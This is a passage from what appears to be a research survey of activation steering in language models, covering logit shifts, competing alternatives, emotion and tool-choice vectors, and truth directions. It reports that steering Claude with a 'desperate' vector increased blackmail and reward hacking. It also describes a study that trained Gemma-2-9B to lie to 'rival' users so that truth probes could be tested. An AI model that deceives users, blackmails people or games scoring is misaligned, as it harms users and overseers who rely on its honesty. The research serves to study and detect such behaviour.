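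Normalization rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length, so a larger steering vector reduces the original activation's effect on the logits. Suppose h has length 10, and the experimenter adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has length 14.1, and scaling it back to 10 multiplies every original logit by 0.71. If the steering vector favours neither of two words, a gap of 4 between their logits shrinks to 2.8. As α grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. The siblings' share of the probability then approaches a fixed value, whereas under the last-layer rule it would fall to zero.

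Normalization inside the network can also weaken a steering vector's effect before it reaches the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors added in layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than vectors added in neighbouring layers. Adding a vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 restored most of the effect.

The term R(α) is harder to predict, because it depends on the prompt. For small pushes, one can replace the network between the steered layer and the output by its best linear approximation around the current activation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how far steering can change the output. If J_k(h) is the gradient of logit k with respect to the steered activation, then

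change in logit k ≈ α J_k(h) · v + (α²/2) × curvature.

J_k(h) · v replaces the fixed shift s_k, so each prompt has its own set of shifts. A vector could raise a sibling's logit after one prompt and lower it after another. With fixed shifts, the effect on the probabilities also depended on the starting probabilities, but the logits always moved in the same way. The last-layer rule still holds approximately for a small push, but the curvature makes the shifts unreliable for a large one.

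Part of the path from a steering vector to the output doesn't depend on the prompt. Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, apply a fixed linear map to whatever they carry. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) calculated the vectors that several heads in Gemma 2 2B produce from refusal vectors. Some of these favoured the same words for all three methods of making the steering vector, while others did not. Each head can therefore add its own shifts to those of the original vector, and the prompt affects how strong those added shifts are.

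The last-layer shift is a better approximation at some layers than at others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's final normalization and output vectors directly to steering vectors from earlier layers. Across three models, the resulting score for the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that word's probability. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a trained nonlinear probe could recover the answers to simple factual questions, but the model's own output vectors could not, and steering had no effect. Steering from "London" to "Paris" worked at layer 22 of 26 but not at the middle layer.

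However, steering can't always require alignment with the output vectors. Billa found that refusal could be steered from the middle layer of a small Llama model, and the persona experiments worked best at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers can evidently turn some directions into the right output. Billa's correlations also cover only the target word, so they don't show whether the same calculation would predict the siblings' shifts.

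Later layers can also cancel the effect of a steering vector, as the activation plateaus described earlier suggest. When Bigelow and colleagues added the direction of a linear probe in a single layer, later layers cancelled its effect on the emotion ratings. Adding probe directions in seven layers at once overcame the cancellation. Difference-of-means vectors worked in a single layer, so the cancellation depends on the direction as well as the layer.

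When the alternatives have an order, steering from one to another can change their probabilities abruptly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In layer 28, they replaced the activation with points along a straight line between the average activations for two answers. Probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, in this task and similar ones with months, letters and ages, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

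If the days lay on a perfectly flat circle, steering along the straight line would have made the days in between more likely, as in the earlier example with months. The curve that the researchers fitted to the activations could bend through 64 dimensions, which may be why the line missed those days. When they moved the activation along this curve instead, with the same start and end points, probability passed from each day to the next in order.

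## What happens to the alternatives that were not steered

To predict how steering affects every alternative, we need to measure the shift in each one, but most steering experiments measure only the target. A few also record which other answer the model gave, or whether the old answer still appeared alongside the new one.

### Five personality labels

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) stud
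ied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct classifies 60 statements from a personality questionnaire. Each statement measures one of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality or open-mindedness. The model is prompted to give exactly one label, so the labels exclude each other, even though a person can be both extraverted and agreeable.

For each trait, Harada and Hamada ranked neurons by how well their activity separated that trait's statements from the rest, and used the top 30%. They boosted a trait by setting its neurons near the top of their range on that trait's statements, and suppressed it by setting them near the bottom of their range on the other statements. They counted an intervention as a success if the predicted label became the target, and as spillover if it changed to a third trait.

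The effect was first measured with a linear probe in layer 16, where probes were most accurate, and only on statements the probe had originally classified correctly.

| Change to the neurons | Effect on the probe's label |
|---|---|
| Boost the target | More changes to the target, with little or no spillover |
| Suppress the original trait | Mostly spillover, spread over the remaining traits |
| Do both | The most reliable switching, above 80% for some traits, with low spillover |

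As in the earlier example of subtracting the bird vector, the other traits' existing scores determined the outcome of suppression. Successes were about a quarter as common as spillover, but we can learn little about the model from that ratio because suppression alone has no target. Each change of label counts as a success for one of the four other traits and as spillover for the other three.

Low spillover under boosting doesn't show that boosting suppressed the siblings, because a sibling's score could rise by less than the target's and never become the highest. The probe's softmax also lowers the other traits' probabilities whenever only the target's score rises.

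The sets of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than chance would predict. The selection method explains some of this. A neuron that is most active on extraversion statements can't also be most active on agreeableness statements, so the ranking tends to separate the sets whether or not the model represents the traits as mutually exclusive.

The model's generated labels were harder to change than the probe's. To change them, Harada and Hamada modified the top 30% of neurons across the whole network as the model answered, but the effects reached only about 50%. "Extraversion" was the easiest label to produce. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" caused about as much spillover as success, often changing the answer to "extraversion" instead. The other two traits responded least.

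Extraversion's neurons overlapped more with those of other traits, so boosting another trait may have boosted extraversion too. The model may also default to "extraversion" whenever something disturbs its activations. Changing random neurons would help distinguish between these explanations.

When Harada and Hamada changed neurons only in layer 16, the generated label almost never switched to the target, even though changes in that layer had reliably switched the probe's label. They suggest that other parts of the network counteract the change. The probe may also have relied on directions that later layers don't use, especially since it was trained on only 60 statements.

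### Answers from memory and from the prompt

Suppose a prompt says "The capital of France is Lyon" and then asks for the capital of France. A model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Lyon" from the prompt. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, steered four models between these two sources. Their vector was the average activation for questions alone minus the average for the same questions preceded by a false passage. Adding it at the last token of the prompt favours memory, and subtracting it favours the passage.

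Lou and colleagues sorted each output by whether it contained only the model's memorized answer, only the passage's answer, both, or neither. The table shows results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. It gives the percentage of outputs that contained only the answer they steered toward, before and after steering.

| Model | Steering toward memory | Steering toward the passage |
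|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

The four categories add up to 100%, so a larger share for one answer limits the share left for the other. When steering raised Gemma's memory-only outputs to 80.9%, its passage-only outputs must have fallen from 52.6% to at most 19.1%. In Llama they fell from 49.4% to at most 43.2%. In Qwen, the passage's answer could have kept its whole share while mixed outputs became less common. But when Lou and colleagues varied the steering strength gradually, the shares of the two answers moved in opposite directions.

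Individual replies were less orderly. In one test, the model read a passage that put the wreck of the Titanic in Saint Petersburg, then had to name the ocean where the ship sank. Without steering, it placed the wreck in "Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean", and no amount of steering toward the passage removed the ocean from its answer. In another test, the passage put George V Coast in Africa, and the model kept naming Africa as the continent even under strong steering toward memory, which should have favoured Antarctica.

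Replies containing two mutually exclusive answers were common in other datasets too. In samples of 100 outputs from each of four datasets, simple text matching found both answers in 34, 32, 23 and 1. Some of these outputs mention an answer only to reject it, as in "Billy Idol, not Dido", which text matching can't distinguish from accepting both. But a language model also classified 30, 30, 18 and 8 of the same outputs as "both".

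Steering can also produce a third answer. One model was asked which college the characters in *Gossip Girl* attend and given a passage with an absurd answer, St Pancras International. It said Yale, which matched neither the passage nor the answer recorded as the one it remembered. Steering toward the passage changed the reply to the name of the characters' school instead of the intended St Pancras International.

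The vector contains more than a choice between two answers. Lou and colleagues also made a vector by comparing questions alone with questions that followed an irrelevant passage. On the ParaConflict dataset, this vector raised the share of answers the model gave from memory from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original vector. Most of the effect on that dataset therefore came from the difference between having a passage and having none. Such a vector can make "Paris" more likely relative to "Lyon" by changing how much the model relies on the passage, without representing either city.

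### Neighbouring words

A vector that targets one rival may do little against the others. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) made vectors that replace one word with a related one, using lists of clues like those in a guessing game. The lists for "bank" and "treasury" both contain "money" and "finance", but the "bank" list adds clues such as "teller" and "account", while the "treasury" list adds clues such as "bonds" and "reserve". The contrast vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of list.

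In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector replaced the intended word. The unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury", and the steered model continued it with "bank". But on prompts that would normally lead to "lender" or "branch", the output shifted to another neighbouring word.

The steering vector "bank minus treasury" leaves out "lender", just as "bird minus mammal" leaves out "fish". Suppose the vectors for "bank", "treasury" and "lender" have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding "bank minus treasury" once raises the logit of "bank" by 2 relative to "treasury", but by only 1 relative to "lender". If the prompt strongly favours "lender", that may not be enough to give "bank" the highest logit.

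Wang and colleagues then averaged the vectors from five source words to the same target. In the simplified example, this average would change the gap between the target and each of the five source words by 1.2, and the gap between the target and any sibling left out by 1. A language model scored the shift toward each of 15 target words on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Word the prompt would normally lead to | Average score with the combined vector |
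|---|---|
| One of the five source words | 0.79 |
| A related word left out of the vector | 0.59 |
| An unrelated word | 0.23 |

The order of the first two rows matches the calculation, and the combined vector evidently works on siblings that were not used to make it. The calculation also predicts that a vector made for a single source word will work best on that word, but those vectors scored only 0.66. Averaging may help by removing accidental features of individual word pairs. For the three targets shown, single-source vectors with the same target had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. In the simplified example, vectors that share a target have a similarity of 0.5, so each real vector probably contains a good deal that is specific to its word pair.

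The scores measure how well the target appeared, so they don't show which siblings became less likely. The sample sentences show that a target can appear without removing its sibling, because only one noun can fill a given position but the other can still appear a few words later. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings. Steering from "shame" toward "guilt" with it produced a sentence in which a character felt guilt "yet the shame still lingered". In another sentence, it turned "treasury" into the bank of a river, which is the right word with the wrong meaning.

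### Choosing a tool

Steering a model away from one option doesn't always make it choose a similar one instead. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could run code, search the web or ask the user a question. Before each step, the model wrote a heading that named one of these tools, further reasoning or a final response. Each step has only one heading, so the options are mutually exclusive at that point.

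For each tool, the researchers subtracted the average activation at the tool's headings from the average at reasoning headings. Adding the resulting vector therefore discourages the tool and encourages reasoning. Across five models, the vectors for the three tools had cosine similarities between 0.32 and 0.64, and the code and search vectors were the most similar pair in every model.

These values could be positive even if the tools' representations were not similar, because all three vectors contrast a tool with reasoning. Sharing one side of a contrast can by itself produce a cosine similarity of about 0.5, as with the language contrasts that shared English. Even if that explains the overlap, a vector that discourages code by encouraging reasoning should also make reasoning more likely relative to search.

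Chen and colleagues steered against the most relevant tool in each type of task. On mathematics problems, steering against code reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35, while accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. In Mistral-7B, tool calls fell from 3.90 to 0.56. These averages count all tools together, so if the models had replaced most of their code calls with searches or questions to the user, the totals would have stayed much higher.

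The effect was smaller when the tool was necessary. On questions that required current information, discouraging search reduced Llama's tool calls only from 2.05 to 1.50, and accuracy fell from 56% to 45%. Some of the remaining calls could have been to other tools, since the total doesn't separate calls by tool.

Suppressing a personality trait scattered the labels because the intervention favoured no replacement. By contrast, steering away from tool use with the tool vector pushes the model toward reasoning, which is an available option in the task.

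### Opposite and neighbouring emotions

Emotions don't exclude each other as strictly as labels or headings do, so counting how often each one ranks first isn't enough to measure them. Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Joy and sadness differ mainly in valence, while anger and excitement both have high arousal.

The vectors for 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow this arrangement. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a model without chat training, using 205,200 new stories that Claude wrote to the same design. The table compares the two main axes along which the vectors vary.

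| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first axis with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second axis with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The valence result was stable, but the arousal result held only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. The two axes together leave about 60% of the variance unexplained, so position on the map can't capture every difference between emotions.

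Subtracting the average of all the vectors forces some of them to point away from each other, as with the centred language vectors described earlier. But with 171 vectors of equal length, the resulting average cosine similarity between pairs is only −1/170, or about −0.006, so the subtraction alone can't explain strong opposition between particular emotions.

In Gemma, the vectors for near-synonyms were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.98 between "joyful" and "happy". Adding the "afraid" vector is therefore nearly the same intervention as adding the "scared" vector. Hollowell did not steer the model, so the replication supports the arrangement of the vectors but not their effects on behaviour.

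According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with a "desperate" vector made blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) more common, while steering with a "calm" vector made them less common. These results don't establish that calm suppresses desperation inside the model, because two vectors can have opposite effects on the same behaviour without pointing in opposite directions.

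Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, directly tested steering along the valence and arousal axes. They computed vectors for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, then looked for directions that matched each model's own valence and arousal ratings of the emotions. The emotions formed a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. The fit was loose, as the standard deviation of the emotions' distances from the centre was roughly a quarter to a third of the average distance.

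This layout is consistent with the positive cosine similarity between sadness and joy in Gemma-2B, because Sun and colleagues removed the component the emotions share by subtracting the average emotion vector before they looked for the axes.

The researchers measured the effects of steering using 130 emotionally neutral prompts and a separate model that rated valence and arousal from 1 to 5. The table shows the change at the greatest steering strength.

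| Direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | little change | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | little change | −0.16 |

Reversing the valence vector reversed its effect on valence but not on arousal, which rose by 0.49 with one sign of the vector and by 0.22 with the other. The average of these changes, about 0.36, is the part that stays the same when the vector changes sign, and only about 0.14 reverses. The researchers had made the two axes exactly perpendicular, so the angle between them would not have predicted either part.

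Sun and colleagues point out that people tend to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. The increase in arousal may therefore come from the words the model used to express a stronger feeling, even if steering never moved the activation along the arousal axis.

### From joy to anger through neutral

If emotions lie on a curve, a straight line from joy to anger may pass through activations that the network rarely produces. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found a V-shaped arrangement, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. The experimenters therefore tested steering Llama-3-70B-Instruct between joy and anger by combining one vector toward neutral with another from neutral toward the target, instead of steering directly.

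In one experiment, the model was asked to write one sentence and was steered in three layers. Each condition produced 20 sentences, which three raters scored from 1 to 10 for pleasantness and coherence.

| Target and route | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

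The detour did not make the angry sentences more coherent, although the share of recognizable English words rose from 46% to 53%. The detour also made the joyful sentences less pleasant, perhaps because part of the push was toward neutral.

The test may say little about curved routes, because adding vectors in sequence doesn't necessarily take the activation to neutral first. If the vectors were simple differences between averages, the sum would be

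(neutral − joy) + (anger − neutral) = anger − joy,

which is exactly the direct vector. The two routes differed here only because the experimenters took each direction from a separately trained probe and rescaled it to length 1. The experiment that moved activations between days of the week followed an actual curve, with a separate intervention at each point, and is a better test of the idea.

Using a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant also presupposes that joy and anger are opposites. A sentence that expressed both would get a middling score, just like a sentence that expressed neither. The experiment shows that the vectors changed the overall tone, but showing that one emotion fell as the other rose would require separate ratings for joy and anger.

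### Reversing neurons in a protein model

Even plainly opposed labels such as "high" and "low" need not correspond to opposite interventions. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) studied ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They used a language model to label each neuron with the kind of protein that activates it most. To generate proteins, they repeatedly hid some amino acids and let ESM-2 replace them while they changed selected neurons.

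Amplifying neurons with "high" labels raised the corresponding property, and amplifying those with "low" labels lowered it. The researchers then multiplied the neurons' activity by −10 and subtracted 5, expecting "low" neurons to behave like "high" ones and vice versa.

| Property | Effect of reversing the neurons |
|---|---|
| GRAVY score (how strongly the protein repels water) | "High" neurons lowered it and "low" neurons raised it |
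| Molecular weight | Both sets raised it |
| Instability index | No clear direction |

Only the GRAVY score behaved like a single axis. For molecular weight, reversing the "low" neurons had the expected effect, but reversing the "high" neurons raised the weight instead of lowering it. A neuron's label describes the proteins that activate it most, which doesn't determine what the network does when that neuron's activity becomes strongly negative. Such a large change could also push the network outside its normal range. Setting the neurons to zero would test whether their ordinary activity raises or lowers the weight.

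Banerjee and colleagues also steered toward two local structures, alpha helices and beta strands. An amino acid in a helix can't also be part of a strand, but a protein can contain both. The protein they steered toward helices had five helical regions, which made up 34% of it, and three strands. The one they steered toward strands had four strands and one helix. These are predictions for a single protein of each type, and the researchers doubt that either would form in a laboratory. Many neurons had labels for both structures, which may be why steering toward one also produced the other.

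### When the alternatives became less common

The clearest losses occurred when the intervention pushed away from a particular alternative as well as toward the target. Harada and Hamada switched the probe's label most reliably this way, and when Lou and colleagues steered Gemma toward memory, the passage's answer lost at least 33 percentage points. When an intervention only removed the original option, the outcome depended on the model's existing biases.

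The effect on the alternatives also depends on how many options the output can hold. A label or heading can hold only one, so a gain for one option means a loss for the others. In outputs that can hold several, such as a sentence, a longer reply or a protein, the alternatives often remained after the target appeared.

None of these experiments compares a sibling's probability with that of unrelated outputs, so they can't distinguish specific suppression of the sibling from competition in the softmax. The losses could also come from general disruption of the model. Lou and colleagues checked for this by steering the model on questions it had answered correctly without steering, with no passage in the prompt. Even steering toward memory reduced accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, although the vector favoured the remembered answer and the prompt contained no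 competing one.

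## Whether true and false are opposite directions

A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so many researchers have treated truth as a single line through activation space, with "true" at one end and "false" at the other. If they are right, every push toward "true" is an equal push away from "false". In symbols, the assumption is

P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ),

where φ is a statement, ¬φ is its negation, and P is the support each has in what the model has learned. Early methods for finding truth in activations took this for granted, so their results can't confirm it.

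### One axis by design

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the assumption part of their training objective. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and computes an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from the first and the average "no" activation from the second, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognizing the answer word. A linear probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes

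[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to every statement would satisfy it, so the second term favours confident answers. As a result, the objective favours a confident answer even when the model has no basis for one. Giving both statements a probability of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, giving both 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, and giving one statement 1 and the other 0 produces a loss of 0.

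This did little harm on the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, where every question had one of two answers. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. However, the two statements in a pair can differ in features other than truth, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the method may find a more prominent feature instead.

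*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used labelled statements and a simpler probe. Its direction, θ, is the difference of means described earlier, the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. The probe gives a statement with activation x a probability σ(θ · x) of being true, where σ is the logistic function. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the probability of being false is σ(−θ · x), so the probe's direction for "false" is always −θ. Even if the probe is accurate, it can't show whether the network itself represents true and false as opposites.

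Marks and Tegmark also used these vectors to steer two LLaMA-2 models while the models labelled statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added θ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

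| Source of the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Text with likely or unlikely endings, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The vectors in the first two rows came from statements about cities and still worked on Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that they represent something general. But the vector in the third row also worked, even though it came from text that was neither true nor false. This may be because the true vocabulary statements were also the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Like other measures based on the gap between two answers, the scores don't distinguish promoting one label from suppressing the other.

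### A second axis for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained only on affirmative statements may partly detect whether the things mentioned in a statement are closely associated. Such an association is a sign of truth in affirmative statements and of falsehood in negated ones. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, and Paris and France are closely associated. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and eventually aligned.

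Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two axes, which they found in models from the Gemma and LLaMA families. One is a general truth direction, g, and the other, p, separates true from false in a way that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. The difference between true and false is then

affirmative statements: g + p

negated statements: g − p.

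In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.415 between these two differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the two differences are equally long, g and p are at right angles, and the formula given earlier for two siblings with a shared component implies that p is about 1.6 times as long as g. The part that depends on negation would then be larger than the general part in this model.

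Vicidomini's other results are consistent with this. They are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it scored the false statement higher about 92% of the time. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

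Because the two differences have negative cosine similarity, adding a truth vector made from affirmative statements should have the side effect of pushing negated statements toward "false", assuming that later layers use these same directions to classify statements as true or false. Adding only g would push both kinds toward "true".

Even for affirmative statements, one direction captures only part of the information. On 45 pairs of familiar facts, Vicidomini's single axis had an AUC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a probe that could use the whole activation. On a mixture of two more varied datasets, the axis had an AUC of 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that the direction varies with the kind of fact.

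Models may learn to separate true from false because of patterns in their training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. Tracking whether a passage had been accurate so far therefore helped the network predict what came next. The network memorized individual facts first and learned to separate true from false only after much longer training.

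The negation axis doesn't change the relationship between true and false within one kind of statement. Reversing g + p still turns "true" into "false" for affirmative statements, and the probe still can't label a statement as neither.

### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added "neither" as an alternative to true and false. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both fall short. The argument depends on measuring support rather than ordinary probability, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. For example, a model that has never encountered a city has little support for any claim about where the city is or isn't.

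A probe with one score and two labels has to label a statement that is neither true nor false as one or the other. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and statements that are neither (0.8, 2). The difference of means between true and false lies along the first coordinate, so the probe scores the third kind almost as high as a true statement. The second coordinate would easily distinguish the third kind, but the probe doesn't learn to use it because it is 0 for both the true and the false statements in the training data.

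Reserving the middle of the scale for uncertain cases helps only if the "neither" statements fall there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried this by adding conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible labels. When the set contained both "true" and "false" or was empty, they counted the answer as "neither". The two-way probes still often confidently labelled "neither" statements as true or false.

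The study used three new datasets, each about half affirmative and half negated.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

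The "neither" statements use invented names, so that no model could have learned anything about them. The 16 models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, one for false statements and one for "neither". Each sentence has a label, but its tokens don't, so the training has three stages. First, a linear classifier called a support vector machine identifies tokens that distinguish sentences with the probe's target label from the rest. Next, the highest-scoring tokens become positive examples if they belong to the ending that determines the sentence's label, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples. Finally, a second support vector machine learns to separate the two groups, which gives the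 probe its direction.

A softmax over the three scores then makes the labels exclusive, but the angles between the directions are fixed by then. The combined probe, sAwMIL, transferred to new topics better than both the two-way probes and an ordinary three-way classifier that used only the last token.

If true and false were exact opposites, the directions of the first two probes would have a cosine similarity of −1. The average over the models was less negative than that, and less negative for sAwMIL than for the ordinary classifier. The researchers also report the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the two directions occupy. It is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. It was 1.73 for the ordinary classifier and 1.93 for sAwMIL. These values correspond to cosine similarities of about −0.8 and −0.5, assuming the common entropy-based definition and vectors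 of equal length. This conversion is rough because the ranks are averages over many models.

Three corners of a regular simplex, measured from its centre, would also have pairwise cosines of −0.5. The probes' training partly explains the observed cosine. Suppose true statements lie at a + d and false ones at a − d, where a is a shared component such as "has a known answer". True and false statements then differ only along d, but a probe that must also separate true statements from unknown ones and from ordinary tokens will use a as well. The vectors a + d and a − d have a cosine similarity of −0.5 if d is about 1.7 times as long as a. The angle is therefore good evidence that "neither" lies off the axis between true and false, but weaker evidence for the further conclusion that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

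The third signal might also be partly a response to the invented words in every "neither" statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins and suggest testing natural examples, such as statements about events that postdate a model's training data.

They also steered the models. They stopped each statement before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", and added or subtracted a truth vector at the last token. Then they compared the log probability of the correct ending with that of a random ending of the same length. If C₊ and C₋ are the changes for the correct ending after adding and subtracting, and R₊ and R₋ are those for the random one, the effect is

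(C₊ − C₋) − (R₊ − R₋).

Subtracting the second bracket removes any shift that applies equally to both endings. The researchers then divided the effect by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. At the strongest setting, the pooled result was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the difference of means.

These effects are moderate. The scores ignore their sign, so they don't show whether adding "true" made the correct ending more or less likely. The researchers did not steer along the "false" and "neither" directions or measure plausible false endings. It is therefore unknown whether steering toward "true" takes more probability from false answers or from expressions of ignorance.

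### Truth directions with and without context

A truth vector may also stop fitting when the prompt contains relevant information. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared each statement's truth vector with and without a passage about the statement in the prompt, using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in another. The statement's truth vector is the activation just before the true answer minus the activation just before the false one.

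In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers but never reached zero. In later layers it mostly stayed the same, though in three of the models it grew again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. If the angle were 60°, half the length of a vector made without the passage would lie along the direction that applies with the passage.

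However, the angle for a statement doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. For a true statement, the vector is the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation, and for a false one it is the reverse. Changing the label would reverse both the vector with the passage and the vector without it, so the angle between them would stay the same. The angles could therefore measure how a passage changes the direction from "No" to "Yes".

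Adarsh and colleagues also used the average difference between true and false answers as a steering vector. They measured how often steering switched the model's answer from true to false or from false to true. The table shows the range over eight datasets, using the layer and steering strength that switched the most answers in each dataset.

| Model | Switched without a passage | Switched with a passage |
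|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98–100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71–100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45–100% | 11–100% |

Qwen's lowest figure, 11%, was for passages that contradicted its knowledge. The other models switched almost every time, but the task allowed only "Yes" and "No", so rejecting one answer meant giving the other.

Near-complete switching suggests that the vector represents more than the word "Yes". Adding a pure "Yes" vector could correct a false "No" but not a false "Yes". This reasoning requires each dataset to contain plenty of both true and false statements. If nearly all the statements were true, the true answer would nearly always be "Yes", and a vector for truth would be hard to tell apart from one for "Yes".

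### The truth or the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this confusion with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who is either an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the expected answer gets the truth backwards.

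Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals in the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the second probe was not just the first one reversed. However, the prompt states the bit that the model lies about, so the second probe may have read a retained copy of that bit rather than anything like a belief.

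Testing a probe on more conversations with allies can't reveal whether it tracks truth or the expected answer, since those conversations don't separate the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but their AUCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. The negation problem has a similar cause, because affirmative statements alone don't separate truth from close association.

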